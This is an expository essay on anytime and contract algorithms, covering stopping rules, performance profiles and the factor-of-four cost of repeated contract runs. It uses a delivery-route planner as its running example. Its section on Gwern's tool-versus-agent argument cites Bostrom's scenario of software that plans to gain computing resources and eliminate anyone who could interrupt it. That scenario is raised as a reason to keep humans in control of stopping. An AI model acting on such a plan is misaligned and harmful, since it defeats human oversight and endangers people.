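# Anytime and contract algorithms: leaving the choice of how long to compute with the user

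## What anytime and contract algorithms are, and why it matters who stops them

An anytime algorithm is an algorithm whose result improves with computing time. For example, a program planning a delivery round with forty addresses can find a route in a fraction of a second by always choosing the nearest remaining address. For as long as it is left running, it can then keep trying to shorten the route by cutting it in two places, reversing the stretch between the cuts, and keeping the change if the total distance falls. Proving that a route is the shortest possible could take far longer than the driver can wait, so somebody or something has to decide how long the program runs.

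The user of such a planner can limit its running time in two ways. She can watch the map and stop the planner when the route looks good enough or when the driver picks up the keys, and it then returns its best tour so far. Or, before it starts, she can give it a limit of two minutes. The choice makes little difference for this planner, but a program that takes the time limit as an input can use a slower, more thorough method that has no tour to return after ninety seconds but has a better one after two minutes. The term "anytime algorithm" covers both *interruptible* algorithms, which a user can stop without notice and still get a usable result, and *contract* algorithms, which need their time allowance at the start and may return nothing useful if someone stops them earlier.

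In both arrangements the user, not the program, chooses how long the program runs. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that control their own computing will outperform those that don't, and that useful tools will therefore keep acquiring agency. If most of that advantage comes from stopping at the right time, a user who decides when to stop needs to be good at it. She may be able to keep that decision and lose little performance if most of the advantage comes from something else.

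### Where the terms come from

The idea developed in the late 1980s among researchers who needed programs to answer before a deadline. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 workshop paper that went online in 2013, started from medical diagnosis. Exact probabilistic reasoning over a large network of symptoms and diseases is intractable in the worst case, and a patient in trouble cannot wait for it. Horvitz complained that computer science treated a result as having value only if the program finished. He wanted methods whose partial results were already useful and improved with more computation, which he called "timewise refinement". People now usually call this work "flexible computation", a label that came later. By 1989, *Bounded Conditioning*, by Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, had "flexible inference" in its subtitle, for a method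 that narrows the upper and lower bounds on a probability as it runs and reaches the exact value if it has the resources to finish.

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm". It describes a robot beside a conveyor belt that has to classify each passing object and then push it into a bin or pick it up. A partition hides part of the belt, and someone behind it puts objects down at irregular intervals. The robot has only the time from when an object clears the partition until it reaches the end of the belt, and two objects close together must share that time. The longer the robot analyzes an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A routine with a fixed running time suits this task poorly. If it needs three seconds and the belt allows two, the robot gets no result, and if the belt allows ten, seven are wasted.

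Dean and Boddy therefore asked for algorithms with three properties: a scheduler can suspend and resume them with negligible overhead, it can end them at any time and get some answer, and the answers improve in some well-behaved way over time. They represent this improvement with a performance profile, which describes answer quality as a function of computing time. In a footnote, they credit Horvitz with a more general treatment of the same problem and call his conclusions entirely compatible with theirs.

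By that definition every anytime algorithm is interruptible. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein widened the class in 1991 to include contract algorithms as well as interruptible ones. Their example of a contract algorithm was RTA* (real-time A*), a search method that Korf presented in 1988 in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*. Before each move in a puzzle, RTA* looks ahead to a fixed depth, which depends on the computation available. It scores each position at that depth by adding the number of moves needed to reach it to an estimate of the number left, then makes one move toward the position with the lowest score. Looking further ahead generally gives a shorter solution. On the Fifteen Puzzle (sliding tiles in a four-by-four frame), Korf had to search 22 moves ahead, examining about 2,600 positions per move, to get solutions averaging 106 moves, twice the optimal average of 53. RTA* is a contract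 algorithm because it fixes the depth before it starts looking ahead. If someone halts the lookahead halfway, some of the possible moves will have scores and others won't.

An interruptible algorithm can always serve as a contract algorithm, because the user can stop it when the agreed time runs out. A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts and keeping the last finished result. A theorem shows that this takes at most four times as long as a single contract that gives the same result.

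Concord, a programming system that predates Russell and Zilberstein's paper, already let the consumer of a subroutine's result decide how long the subroutine ran. That consumer would usually have been another piece of software.

### Putting quality and delay on one scale

To say that someone stopped at a good or bad moment, one needs a measure that combines how good the answer is with how late it came. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (2018), give the standard form. A time-dependent utility function U(q, t) is the worth of a result of quality q delivered at time t. Often it splits into two parts:

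U(q, t) = U_I(q) − U_C(t)

Here U_I(q) is the value of the result leaving time aside, and U_C(t) is the cost of having waited until t.

Suppose a delivery firm saves one dollar for each kilometre the planner cuts from the tour and loses two dollars for each minute the van waits. Suppose also that each minute of computing cuts half as many kilometres as the minute before.

| Minutes run | Kilometres saved | Cost of waiting | Utility | Gain from the last minute |
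|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | $2 | $8.00 | +$8.00 |
| 2 | 15.00 | $4 | $11.00 | +$3.00 |
| 3 | 17.50 | $6 | $11.50 | +$0.50 |
| 4 | 18.75 | $8 | $10.75 | −$0.75 |
| 5 | 19.38 | $10 | $9.38 | −$1.38 |
| 6 | 19.69 | $12 | $7.69 | −$1.69 |

The firm does best to stop at three minutes, although the tour would keep getting shorter. The last column corresponds to the *value of computation*, the expected gain in utility from one more step of computing, minus the utility lost by taking that step. Horvitz, in *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (1988), treated this value as what decision theory should optimize when resources are short. *Reflection and action under scarce resources*, a 1989 paper by Horvitz and co-authors, used an expected value of computation to choose between reflecting further on a problem and acting.

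Dean and Boddy describe a case with a simple stopping rule. Suppose a robot's only goal is to minimize the total time it spends thinking and acting. If r(s) is the time its best reaction takes after s seconds of deliberation, the total is s + r(s). The robot should keep deliberating while another second of thought shortens the reaction by more than a second, and stop once the slope of r rises above −1.

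Real cases are harder because nobody has the next row of the table. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the "expected" quantity in the definition. The obvious rule is to look one step ahead and continue if the next step seems likely to be worth the time. Svegliato and colleagues point out that this works when returns diminish steadily, but algorithms often stall for a while and then improve, and the one-step rule stops them during the stall. An exact calculation would have to account for every later opportunity to continue or stop, which is usually intractable, so practical controllers rely on estimates.

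Delay can also reduce an answer's value by multiplication instead of subtraction. In Horvitz's main example, an automated system in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient with fast-changing respiratory symptoms has a certain condition, and the decision to give an expensive treatment depends on the estimate. Delay multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero, so a minute's wait loses more when the answer is worth more, whereas under subtraction the loss is the same for any answer. In both cases, combining the rising precision with the growing urgency gives a curve with a peak, and the best time to stop is at that peak.

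Horvitz then considers what happens if the patient gets worse. When oxygenation becomes critical, the discount steepens, and a rough method that improves quickly at first overtakes the sampling method that would have won with more time. If blood pressure collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computing may beat both. Horvitz sketched these curves rather than measuring them, but they illustrate that urgency can change which method to run as well as how long to run it.

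### Stopping, selection and division

Controlling computation therefore involves several decisions. *Stopping* is deciding how long to run. *Selection* is deciding which computation to do next, such as which stretch of the tour to rework or, in the intensive-care unit, which method of inference to use. *Division* is deciding how to split the total computing time among several tasks, as when a firm with six vans has ten minutes of computing to divide among their tours.

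Dean and Boddy's paper gave the field its name, but it is largely about dividing processor time among tasks. The belt sets a deadline for each object, and a scheduler allocates the robot's processor time among the objects in view. It gives each small slice of time to the object whose classification would gain most from it. If every task has diminishing returns, making the slices small enough brings the schedule as close to optimal as desired. The result also assumes, among other things, that the right response to one object does not depend on the response to another and that switching between tasks takes almost no time.

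Korf's lookahead search shows that a great deal can depend on selecting which lines of moves to examine, a decision that a time limit does not control. Its pruning rule drops a line as soon as the line's cost reaches that of the best alternative at the horizon. With 100,000 positions per move on the Ninety-Nine Puzzle, pruning extended the horizon from 10 moves to 50. The amount of computing was the same in both cases, so the whole gain came from skipping hopeless lines. This is a single puzzle with a well-behaved distance estimate, so the factor of five will not carry over to other problems.

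The user of an interruptible algorithm decides when to stop it while it runs, whereas the user of a contract algorithm sets the total running time in advance. Under both designs, the tool still chooses what to work on next, such as which part of a tour a route planner reworks. It also decides how to divide the time among tasks, unless the user sets a separate limit for each one.

### Gwern's argument and a reply to it

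Gwern's essay responds to a proposal for making advanced AI safe. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that AI could stay in "tool mode", like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a person decides whether to drive it. An agent would compute the same best action and then carry it out.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* raises two objections to tool AIs. The first is economic: people in the loop are slow. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The second, which bears on anytime algorithms, is about intelligence. Gwern holds that the freedom to act improves a system's answers, even when answers are all anyone wants from it, because computing itself involves many actions. A neural network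 can choose which parts of its input to work on (attention) and how long to keep working (adaptive computation). A system can also choose its training examples, its own settings and the experiments that would teach it most. Gwern argues that an image classifier that adapts its computing to the image will be faster at a given accuracy than one that always runs the same number of iterations.

An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better where action helps. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, a condition Gwern himself adds. The argument seems sound, but it doesn't establish how much better the agent would be, and the difference could be as small as one part in a thousand.

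Gwern's examples of how large the gains can be come mainly from statistics and computer science, and they cover all three decisions. A clinical trial that analyses its data as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Dividing observations unevenly, with more for the quantities that prove hardest to estimate, can improve on an even split by 50% or more. Queueing theory gives an example of selection. If each arrival compares two queues and joins the shorter one, the longest expected delay is far shorter than if arrivals join a queue at random. Nearly all of that improvement comes from having a second option, and a third adds little. The studies of adaptive computation that the essay cites date from 2016 to 2021. Gwern also concedes that systems free to make all these decisions are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

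Gwern writes in one of his notes that a network trained only to reduce its errors would spend as long as possible on every problem, so its designers penalize it for each iteration. The size of the penalty, he writes, will depend on the cost of the hardware and on what the results are worth to the humans. The network cannot work this out from the problem alone, so someone outside has to set the penalty, either once in advance or case by case.

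So a user who decides when to stop may still keep most of the gain. The tool can still handle selection and division, since pruning and scheduling work no matter who decides when to stop. The user also has an advantage in making that decision, because she knows whether the driver is about to leave and how much today's round matters. But she cannot easily tell whether the planner has stalled for good or is about to find a better tour, and watching it takes up her time. If she sets a limit beforehand, she doesn't have to watch, but she also can't use what the run would have revealed.

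We can use the delivery figures to put a number on "most of the gain". A planner that always runs for one minute, our example of a tool with no control over its computing, yields $8.00. Perfect stopping yields $11.50. A user who stops the planner after two minutes gets $11.00, which captures six-sevenths of the available improvement. A user who goes to make coffee and comes back after six minutes gets $7.69, less than the fixed minute yields. The reply to Gwern is a claim about which of these users is more typical and how much of the total benefit depends on stopping.

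There is a safety reason to want the reply to be right. Gwern quotes a passage from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about software that plans its own search for a solution. Such software might arrive at a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. A tool that doesn't control how long it runs has at least one fewer decision to plan around. But it still selects a solution, and Bostrom's plan would arise in that selection, so a stop button addresses only part of the concern.

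The founding papers do not settle the matter, because in them a person seldom stops the algorithm. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems of systems built from several anytime algorithms and assigns control to another level of the same system. Svegliato and colleagues write that "the system must decide when to interrupt", and they assume that only the algorithm's progress is uncertain and that how much value is lost to delay is already known. A user would know that loss better than a program, but the assumption leaves no need to ask. Dean and Boddy give control to a scheduler. In Horvitz's intensive-care unit, a physician states before the patient arrives how fast an answer loses value with delay, and the program applies that judgement on its own. The equivalent in the delivery firm is a dispatcher who enters the price of a minute's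 waiting once and then leaves the program to decide when to stop.

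## What an interruption returns, and how performance profiles are made

People interrupted programs long before anytime algorithms existed. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, gives the two traditional reasons: nobody needs the result any more, or something more urgent needs the processor for a while. The unfinished work doesn't have to be useful in either case. Anytime algorithms added a third reason, that whoever is waiting considers the result so far good enough. This requires a usable result at the moment of stopping and some way to judge it.

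Zilberstein's 1996 survey lists seven desirable properties of anytime algorithms. An algorithm that lacks one can still be useful, but its user loses the benefit of that property.

### Seven properties, and what the user loses without them

If an algorithm lacks *interruptibility*, as a contract algorithm does, a user who stops it early may get nothing. Even an interruptible algorithm usually has no result to return at the start. The delivery planner needs a fraction of a second to build its first tour, but when any workable schedule is hard to find, a scheduling program could spend most of its run without one.

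*Preemptability* means that the algorithm can pause and resume with little overhead. Dean and Boddy needed it for their scheduler. For a user, it makes stopping reversible. She can halt the planner, see on the map that the tour is too long, and let the same run continue. Without preemptability, the planner has to start again, and she has to wait while it repeats the work it had already done.

*Monotonicity* means that the result never gets worse with more computing time or better input. Without it, a user who waits another minute can end up with a longer tour than the one she turned down. *Consistency* means that quality depends closely on computing time and varies little between runs of the same length. Without it, a two-minute limit can produce a good tour in one run and a poor one in the next. This most affects users of contract algorithms, who have to choose the limit from past experience.

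*Diminishing returns* means that the large improvements come early. When an algorithm has this property, a user can safely judge by recent progress whether to stop. Hansen and Zilberstein prove in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (2001) that looking only one step ahead is optimal if the expected gain from a step never rises as the result improves, the penalty for each further step is at least as large as for the one before, and checking takes negligible time. They give bounded conditioning, which narrows the bounds on a probability, as an example of where this fails, because its expected improvement can be flat for the next few steps and substantial after that.

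The remaining two properties concern quality. *Measurable quality* means that someone can determine exactly how good a result is, if necessary afterwards and by a slow method. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the algorithm improves its results at all. *Recognizable quality* means that the program or its user can determine how good a result is quickly, during the run.

### Judging a result before the run is over

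Quality can be measurable without being recognizable. A route planner can display the length of its current tour at any moment, but Hansen and Zilberstein explain that this isn't enough to judge the tour's quality, because the length of the shortest tour depends on the addresses. Suppose the planner is showing a tour of 260 kilometres. If the shortest tour is 250 kilometres, the current one is 4% too long and the dispatcher might as well send the van. If the shortest is 100 kilometres, the current one is more than two and a half times as long as it needs to be.

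Researchers therefore usually define quality as the cost of the current solution divided by the cost of the optimal one. The two tours then score 2.6 and 1.04. This quality is measurable, since an exact solver could find the optimum overnight, but it is not recognizable, because nobody knows the optimum while the planner is running.

A lower bound on the length of the optimal tour allows a rough estimate of the current tour's quality. Svegliato and colleagues use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the addresses. A round tour with one leg removed still connects all the addresses, so no tour can be shorter than this network. If the network measures 90 kilometres and the current tour 120, the optimum lies between them, and the current tour is at most a third too long. Svegliato and colleagues divide the network's length by the tour's, so that 1 is perfect,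 and would put this tour's quality at 90/120, or 0.75. If the optimum is in fact 112 kilometres, the true quality is 112/120, or 0.93. Even the optimal tour would score only 90/112, or 0.80, on their scale, so the score would never reach 0.90, however long a user waited for it.

Some systems use the error bound as the measure of quality. Hansen and Zilberstein cite Horvitz's work on belief networks and a method by de Givry and Verfaillie for constraint problems as examples. Quality is then recognizable by definition, but it depends on the bound as well as the solution. The gap between tour and bound can shrink because the program found a shorter tour or because it found a better bound. In the second case the van drives the same route, and the user has only learned that the route was better than she could previously prove.

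Of the seven properties, recognizable quality probably matters most to a user who has to decide whether to continue. A run that lacks one of the others may go badly, but she can see that and act on it. If she can't judge the result, she can only go by how much time has passed. A stop button is then little more useful than a time limit, though it still lets her respond to events outside the program, such as the driver being ready to leave.

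The usual way to secure monotonicity is to return the best result found so far instead of the latest. This works for tours even though the optimum is unknown, because the program only has to compare their lengths. With an estimate, the program would need the true value to identify the better result. Suppose it estimates the chance of heads by tossing a simulated fair coin. After one head and one tail, its estimate of 0.5 is exactly right, but the third toss must change it to either 0.33 or 0.67. The program can't go back to 0.5, because it has no way to determine that 0.5 was better. More tosses reduce the error on average, but a later interruption can still return a worse estimate than an earlier one.

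### Certainty, accuracy and specificity

In 1994, Zilberstein decided against using one scale of quality for all anytime algorithms, because they approach the exact result in completely different ways. He distinguishes three measures, each for a different kind of unfinished answer.

With *certainty*, the quality is the degree of confidence that the result is correct. For example, each round of the standard randomized test for prime numbers detects a composite number with a probability of at least three-quarters, so a composite number has less than one chance in a million of passing ten rounds. A user who stops after two rounds gets the same answer, "probably prime", but with less confidence that it is correct, and if it is wrong, it is entirely wrong.

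*Accuracy* measures quality by the distance from the exact answer, or by a guaranteed limit on that distance. Bounded conditioning might report after one second that the probability of a disease is between 0.2 and 0.6, and after ten seconds that it is between 0.35 and 0.45. If the physician treats whenever the probability exceeds 0.7, the first answer is enough, but if she treats whenever it exceeds 0.3, she needs to wait for the narrower range. The program can't determine whether the first answer is enough unless someone has given it her threshold.

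With *specificity*, the result is correct from the start and gains detail over time. A delivery plan might first assign vans to districts, then to streets, then to doors. If planning stops early, the driver has to work out the rest. Hansen and Zilberstein note that a run-time monitor may be unable to predict how much improvisation an abstract plan will need. An experienced driver could probably make a fair estimate from the half-detailed plan.

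### Unfinished steps and actions already taken

There is always some delay between interrupting an anytime algorithm and getting its result. *Anytime Algorithm Development Tools* (Grass and Zilberstein, 1995) describes a toolkit that turns an ordinary iterative program into an interruptible one. The programmer isolates a single improvement step, and the toolkit repeats that step inside code that tracks the time. Nothing can interrupt a step in progress, so a user who presses stop has to wait for the current step to finish. Grass and Zilberstein therefore tell programmers to make the step as small as possible.

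The running example is quicksort. Each step picks a pivot from a stretch of the list and moves the larger entries to one side of it and the smaller ones to the other. The first step goes through the whole list and later steps go through smaller and smaller pieces, so the wait after pressing stop tends to be longest at the beginning.

Whether the run can resume depends on where the program stores its progress. A conventional program stores it in internal state, which disappears when someone stops the program. The toolkit stores it next to the data. For quicksort, it stores a list of the boundaries between the pieces. The user can then resume the run later, or let it continue past the time she originally allowed.

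The toolkit also changes the list in place. Between steps, the list always holds all its entries in some partly sorted order. In the middle of a swap, it could have one entry duplicated and another missing, which is a good reason to protect the step from interruption. The original order is lost after the first step, so anyone who might want it back has to copy the list beforehand.

These are small worries as long as the program only computes. Zilberstein's method for combining anytime algorithms assumes functions without side effects, so each works on its own copy of the input and alters nothing else. But the delivery planner might send every improvement to the drivers' phones as soon as it finds one. Moving a parcel from one van to another would then take two messages, and a stop between them would leave the parcel on both drivers' lists or on neither. Keeping the best tour in memory would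 not help, since the drivers would already be on the road. The designer could make the two messages a single uninterruptible step, which would lengthen the wait slightly, or hold back all messages until the search is over. A robot arm that has already lifted something off the belt has no such option, so a usable response to the stop button has to include putting the object down somewhere safe.

### Building a profile from many runs

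A user who can't judge the current result, or who has to set the time limit before there is a result, can use the algorithm's performance on earlier problems as a guide. A performance profile summarizes those earlier runs.

Grass and Zilberstein built a toolkit that makes performance profiles automatically. The programmer supplies one function that generates problems like those the algorithm will be used on, and another that scores a result. The toolkit first runs the algorithm on a few problems to find out how long it usually takes to finish, and uses this to set the range and resolution of a table. It then generates many problems and runs the algorithm on each in small slices of time, scoring the result after every slice until the algorithm finishes. For quicksort, they ran 200 trials on lists of 200 entries and stored counts of the scores in a table of 20 time steps by 20 quality levels,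 which takes up hardly any memory.

The scoring function can be misleading. Grass and Zilberstein sort in descending order and score a list by the percentage of entries that are smaller than their left neighbour. A shuffled list scores about 50 by chance and a sorted one scores 100. A list that runs from 100 down to 1 and then from 200 down to 101 scores above 99, because all but one of its 199 neighbouring pairs are in the right order, yet every entry is a hundred places from where it belongs. Quicksort doesn't produce such lists, because its first step separates large entries from small ones. Another sorting method might, and its profile would then greatly overstate the quality of its results.

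Zilberstein's 1996 survey builds a profile for a tour-improvement algorithm much like the delivery planner, using randomly generated problems with 50 cities. He plots each outcome as a point, with computing time on one axis and quality on the other, where quality is the percentage by which the tour has shrunk from its initial length. Averaging the quality at each time gives a curve called the *expected performance profile*. This measure of quality has the advantage of being recognizable, since the program can always calculate it from the initial and current lengths. But it also depends on how bad the initial tour was, so a tour that has shrunk by 30% from a terrible start may still be longer than one that has shrunk by 5% from a good one.

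Often a simple formula describes the curve well enough. One that Zilberstein used in 1994, to work out how two algorithms in sequence should share their time, is

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1 at a rate set by λ. The formula can be rearranged to −ln(1 − Q) = λt, so plotting −ln(1 − Q) against time for measured data should give a straight line through the origin with slope λ. The measured column below contains invented averages for a delivery planner, where quality is the share of the eventual saving found so far.

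| Minutes | Measured average Q | −ln(1 − Q) | Fitted Q with λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.77 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 2.41 | 0.91 |

The best-fitting slope is 0.60 per minute, which means that the planner halves the remaining distance to its final result about every 70 seconds. The dispatcher can use this rate to set a time limit. If the full saving is worth $20 and each minute of waiting costs $2, the expected utility after t minutes is 20(1 − e^(−0.6t)) − 2t. This peaks when the expected saving is growing by $2 a minute, the same rate as the cost of waiting. Solving 12e^(−0.6t) = 2 gives a limit of just under three minutes.

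### What an average hides

Two algorithms can have the same expected profile and still behave very differently. Suppose a second planner saves nothing until it finds a tour that is 20 kilometres shorter, and has an even chance of finding one in each minute. On average it has saved 10 kilometres after one minute, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, exactly as much as the delivery firm's planner in the earlier table, so the two have the same expected profile.

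For the person with the stop button they are completely different. With the gradual planner she does best to stop at three minutes, for a utility of $11.50, and watching it adds nothing. If she comes back after three minutes to the all-or-nothing planner, she also averages $11.50, but one time in eight she finds no saving at all. If she watches it instead and stops it the moment the better tour appears, she waits two minutes on average and gets $16. So watching is worth $4.50 with one planner and nothing with the other, and the expected profile can't tell her which one she has. (Dean and Boddy had a class for algorithms that deliver nothing until a fixed moment and then everything, which they called "one-shot improvement". Averaged over problems that finish at different moments, such algorithms can look smooth.)

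Other kinds of profile keep more of the information. Suppose that the firm has records of ten runs, again with quality as a percentage of the eventual saving:

| Quality after one minute | Quality of the same runs after two minutes |
|---|---|
| 40 (four runs) | 40, 60, 80, 80 |
| 60 (five runs) | 60, 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| 80 (one run) | 80 |

The expected profile reduces this to two averages, 54 after one minute and 72 after two. An *interval profile* gives the lowest and highest quality at each time, here 40 and 80 at both times. A cautious user would want this profile, though an eleventh run could still do worse than the worst of the ten. A *distributional profile*, written Pr(q_j | t), gives the probability of each quality level q_j after running for time t. After two minutes, the probabilities are 10% for 40, 20% for 60 and 70% for 80.

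All three describe what to expect before the run starts. Hansen and Zilberstein defined the *dynamic profile*, Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt), to take account of what has happened since. It gives the probability that the result will have quality q_j if the algorithm runs for a further time Δt, given that the current result has quality q_i. In the ten runs, a result at 60 has a four-in-five chance of reaching 80 a minute later. On average, a result at 40 gains 25 points in the next minute, a result at 60 gains 16, and a result at 80 gains nothing. The expected profile predicts a gain of 18 points whatever the current quality. Run-time monitors use dynamic profiles to decide when to stop, but they can do so only if quality is recognizable, since otherwise there is no q_i to look up.

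For algorithms that work on the output of other algorithms, a *conditional profile* also accounts for the quality of the input. Grass and Zilberstein's example chooses as many non-overlapping jobs as it can from a list. It relies on quicksort to order the jobs by finishing time first, so cutting the sorting short makes the selection worse. They profiled the selection step on lists with sorting scores from 50 to 99. Its results also varied much more on badly sorted lists, so a user who cuts the sorting short gets a less predictable selection.

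Even a dynamic profile leaves out how a run reached its current quality. A run that has been stuck at a quality of 60 for a long time gets the same prediction as one that has just reached 60. This assumes that what comes next depends only on the current quality (the Markov property). Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Using performance profile trees to improve deliberation control*, tested how much this matters in vehicle routing and factory scheduling. They found that stopping decisions based on a quality table often allowed too much computing, because the table could not distinguish runs that had stopped improving from runs that would improve further. Their *performance profile tree* stores the whole history of each past run as a branch, so the prediction depends on the path as well as the current quality. Someone who has been watching the planner has also seen that path, but may not interpret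 it correctly.

### Where profiles mislead

More detailed profiles need more data. In the ten runs above, the prediction that a result at 80 will stay at 80 rests on a single case. Larson and Sandholm used 1,000 problems for vehicle routing and 10,000 for scheduling. A table with the 1,943 time steps and 551 quality levels they chose for routing has just over a million cells, and each run passes through fewer than two thousand of them. Svegliato and colleagues complain that building a profile often requires solving more than a thousand problems, which could take days or weeks if the problems are complex. Profiles can be built from fewer. When Larson and Sandholm repeated their experiments with as few as 50 problems, every method got worse, but the methods' ranking stayed the same.

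Measuring how quality improves until a problem is solved requires running the algorithm to the end, which is infeasible for the hardest problems. Larson and Sandholm stopped a routing run after 250 iterations without improvement. This is sensible, but it means that a run was recorded as finished even if it would have found a much better route after stalling for 300 iterations. Any profile made this way will underestimate the benefit of running longer.

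A profile also applies only to the distribution of problems used to make it. In the routing experiments, each training problem was a random selection of 60 deliveries from a pool of 210, and each test problem came from another 90, all from one dispatch center with 15 trucks. If the center took on a new district with narrow streets and heavier parcels, nobody could say in advance how far the old profile still applied. Svegliato and colleagues add that changing the algorithm requires a new profile, and that a profile depends on the processor and memory conditions under which it was made. They avoid profiles by predicting performance from the progress of the current run alone.

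The fitted curve can predict quality badly on a single hard round and still be a good guide to when to stop. Suppose the dispatcher uses it to set the three-minute limit, and today the planner progresses at a third of its usual speed, with λ = 0.2. From the profile she expected 83% of the saving, but she gets 45%. Her utility after three minutes is still $3.02, and the best she could have done on this round, by waiting nearly half a minute longer, is $3.07. Each extra minute also achieves less on a slow round, so there is little reason to wait much longer.

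A stall is much more expensive. If the planner finds nothing for four minutes and then saves 18 kilometres during the fifth, stopping at three minutes costs her $6 and saves no distance, while five minutes would have earned her $8. Watching the screen would not have helped, because it would have shown no improvement by then. She could have used a dynamic profile or a tree to predict the later improvement, but only if enough of the earlier runs had stalled in the same way and whoever recorded them had let them continue.

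## Theorems on the cost of not knowing the deadline

The tour-improving planner has a usable tour at almost every moment, so adding a stop button doesn't slow it down. Many good methods work differently. Dynamic programming fills in a table of partial solutions and reads the answer off at the end, so a user who stops it with the table half full may get nothing. In *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014) give dynamic programming as a typical contract algorithm, and add that contract algorithms tend to be simpler to construct than interruptible ones. Suppose the delivery firm's most thorough planner is a contract algorithm, and the dispatcher can't say when the driver will be ready. There is a general way to give her a stop button anyway, and mathematicians have worked out exactly how much extra computing time it requires.

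### Running the same program again and again

The method is to run the contract algorithm repeatedly with growing time allowances and keep the last finished result, which requires no change to the algorithm itself. People had done this informally for particular algorithms. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) mentions a technique for approximate probabilistic reasoning in which the user limits how many variables the program may consider together. A higher limit gives a better answer but takes longer, so the technique's designers proposed running it with successively higher limits.

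In 1991 Russell and Zilberstein suggested doubling the time allowed for each successive run. With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, the results arrive at minutes 1, 3, 7 and 15. The worst time to stop is just before a run ends, because the user has waited through nearly all of it but gets nothing from that run.

| Length of run (minutes) | Ends at minute | Longest run finished just before then | Stopping time divided by that length |
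|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

A dispatcher who stops just before minute 15 gets the 4-minute result. If she had known the deadline, she could have had a 15-minute result. The unfinished run took eight of her fifteen minutes, the run that produced her tour took four, and the earlier runs whose results it replaced took three.

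The *acceleration ratio* is the worst value that the last column can take, or approach, over all possible stopping times. For doubling it is 4, which means that on a processor four times as fast, the repeated runs would always give at least as good a result as someone who knew the deadline would get from a single run on the original processor. The definition assumes that a longer run never gives a worse result, and that nobody presses stop before the first run has finished, since no schedule could guarantee anything then.

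The ratio at a typical stop is lower than at the worst one. If the dispatcher waits a moment longer and stops at minute 15, she gets the 8-minute result, and the ratio is 1.875. In a long series of runs, the ratio climbs from about 2 to about 4 during each run and then drops back, so it averages about 3 for someone who stops at a random moment within a run.

### Why doubling is the best choice

Suppose each run is b times as long as the one before, so the lengths are 1, b, b², and so on. The run of length bᵏ ends at time

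1 + b + … + bᵏ = (bᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

Just before that, the longest finished run has length bᵏ⁻¹. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio that approaches b²/(b − 1) as k grows. If we write b as 1 + x, this becomes

(1 + x)²/x = x + 2 + 1/x

The sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is smallest when the number is 1, so the best growth factor is b = 2 and the ratio is 4. If the runs grow more slowly, the program spends too much time on runs that it will soon replace, and if they grow faster, it spends too long on a run that the user may cut off. Small departures from doubling raise the ratio only slightly, to 4.5 for growth factors of 1.5 and 3, but runs that grow by only 10% each time give a ratio of 12.1.

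Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, showed that no sequence, even a less regular one, can beat 4 on a single processor. The idea of the proof is easiest to follow in a simplified, single-processor version of the later argument by Bernstein and colleagues.

Let Sₖ be the total length of the first k runs, so that run k on its own has length Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁. We can assume that each run is longer than the last, since a run that isn't adds nothing. Suppose the ratio never exceeds r. A user who stops just before run k + 1 ends has waited for a time Sₖ₊₁ and gets the result of run k, so

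Sₖ₊₁ ≤ r(Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁)

Now let Pₖ = Sₖ₊₁/Sₖ, the factor by which run k + 1 increases the total. Dividing both sides by Sₖ gives

Pₖ ≤ r(1 − 1/Pₖ₋₁)

For any positive P, 1 − 1/P is at most P/4, because (P − 2)² can't be negative. Therefore Pₖ ≤ (r/4)Pₖ₋₁. If r were less than 4, each growth factor would be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed percentage, so one would eventually fall below 1. The total time would then shrink, which is impossible.

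A schedule that keeps the ratio below four eventually fails, but this can take a long time. If we try to hold the ratio to 3.9, starting with runs of one and two minutes, the inequalities above allow sixteen useful runs. The schedule fails only after forty days, when the seventeenth run would have to be shorter than the sixteenth to finish in time. The factor of four applies when the deadline could be arbitrarily far away. A dispatcher who is sure to stop between one minute and one hour from now could have a ratio of about 3.5, which is still only a small improvement.

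The theorem also assumes that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues note that some contract algorithms can save information from one run and use it to speed up the next, in which case not knowing the deadline would waste less time. They also note that many programs accept a setting, such as a search depth, that controls the running time only loosely. A search that can look at most ten moves ahead may take far less time than its worst case, and then the program can't schedule its runs as precisely as in the table.

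### A factor in time, not in quality

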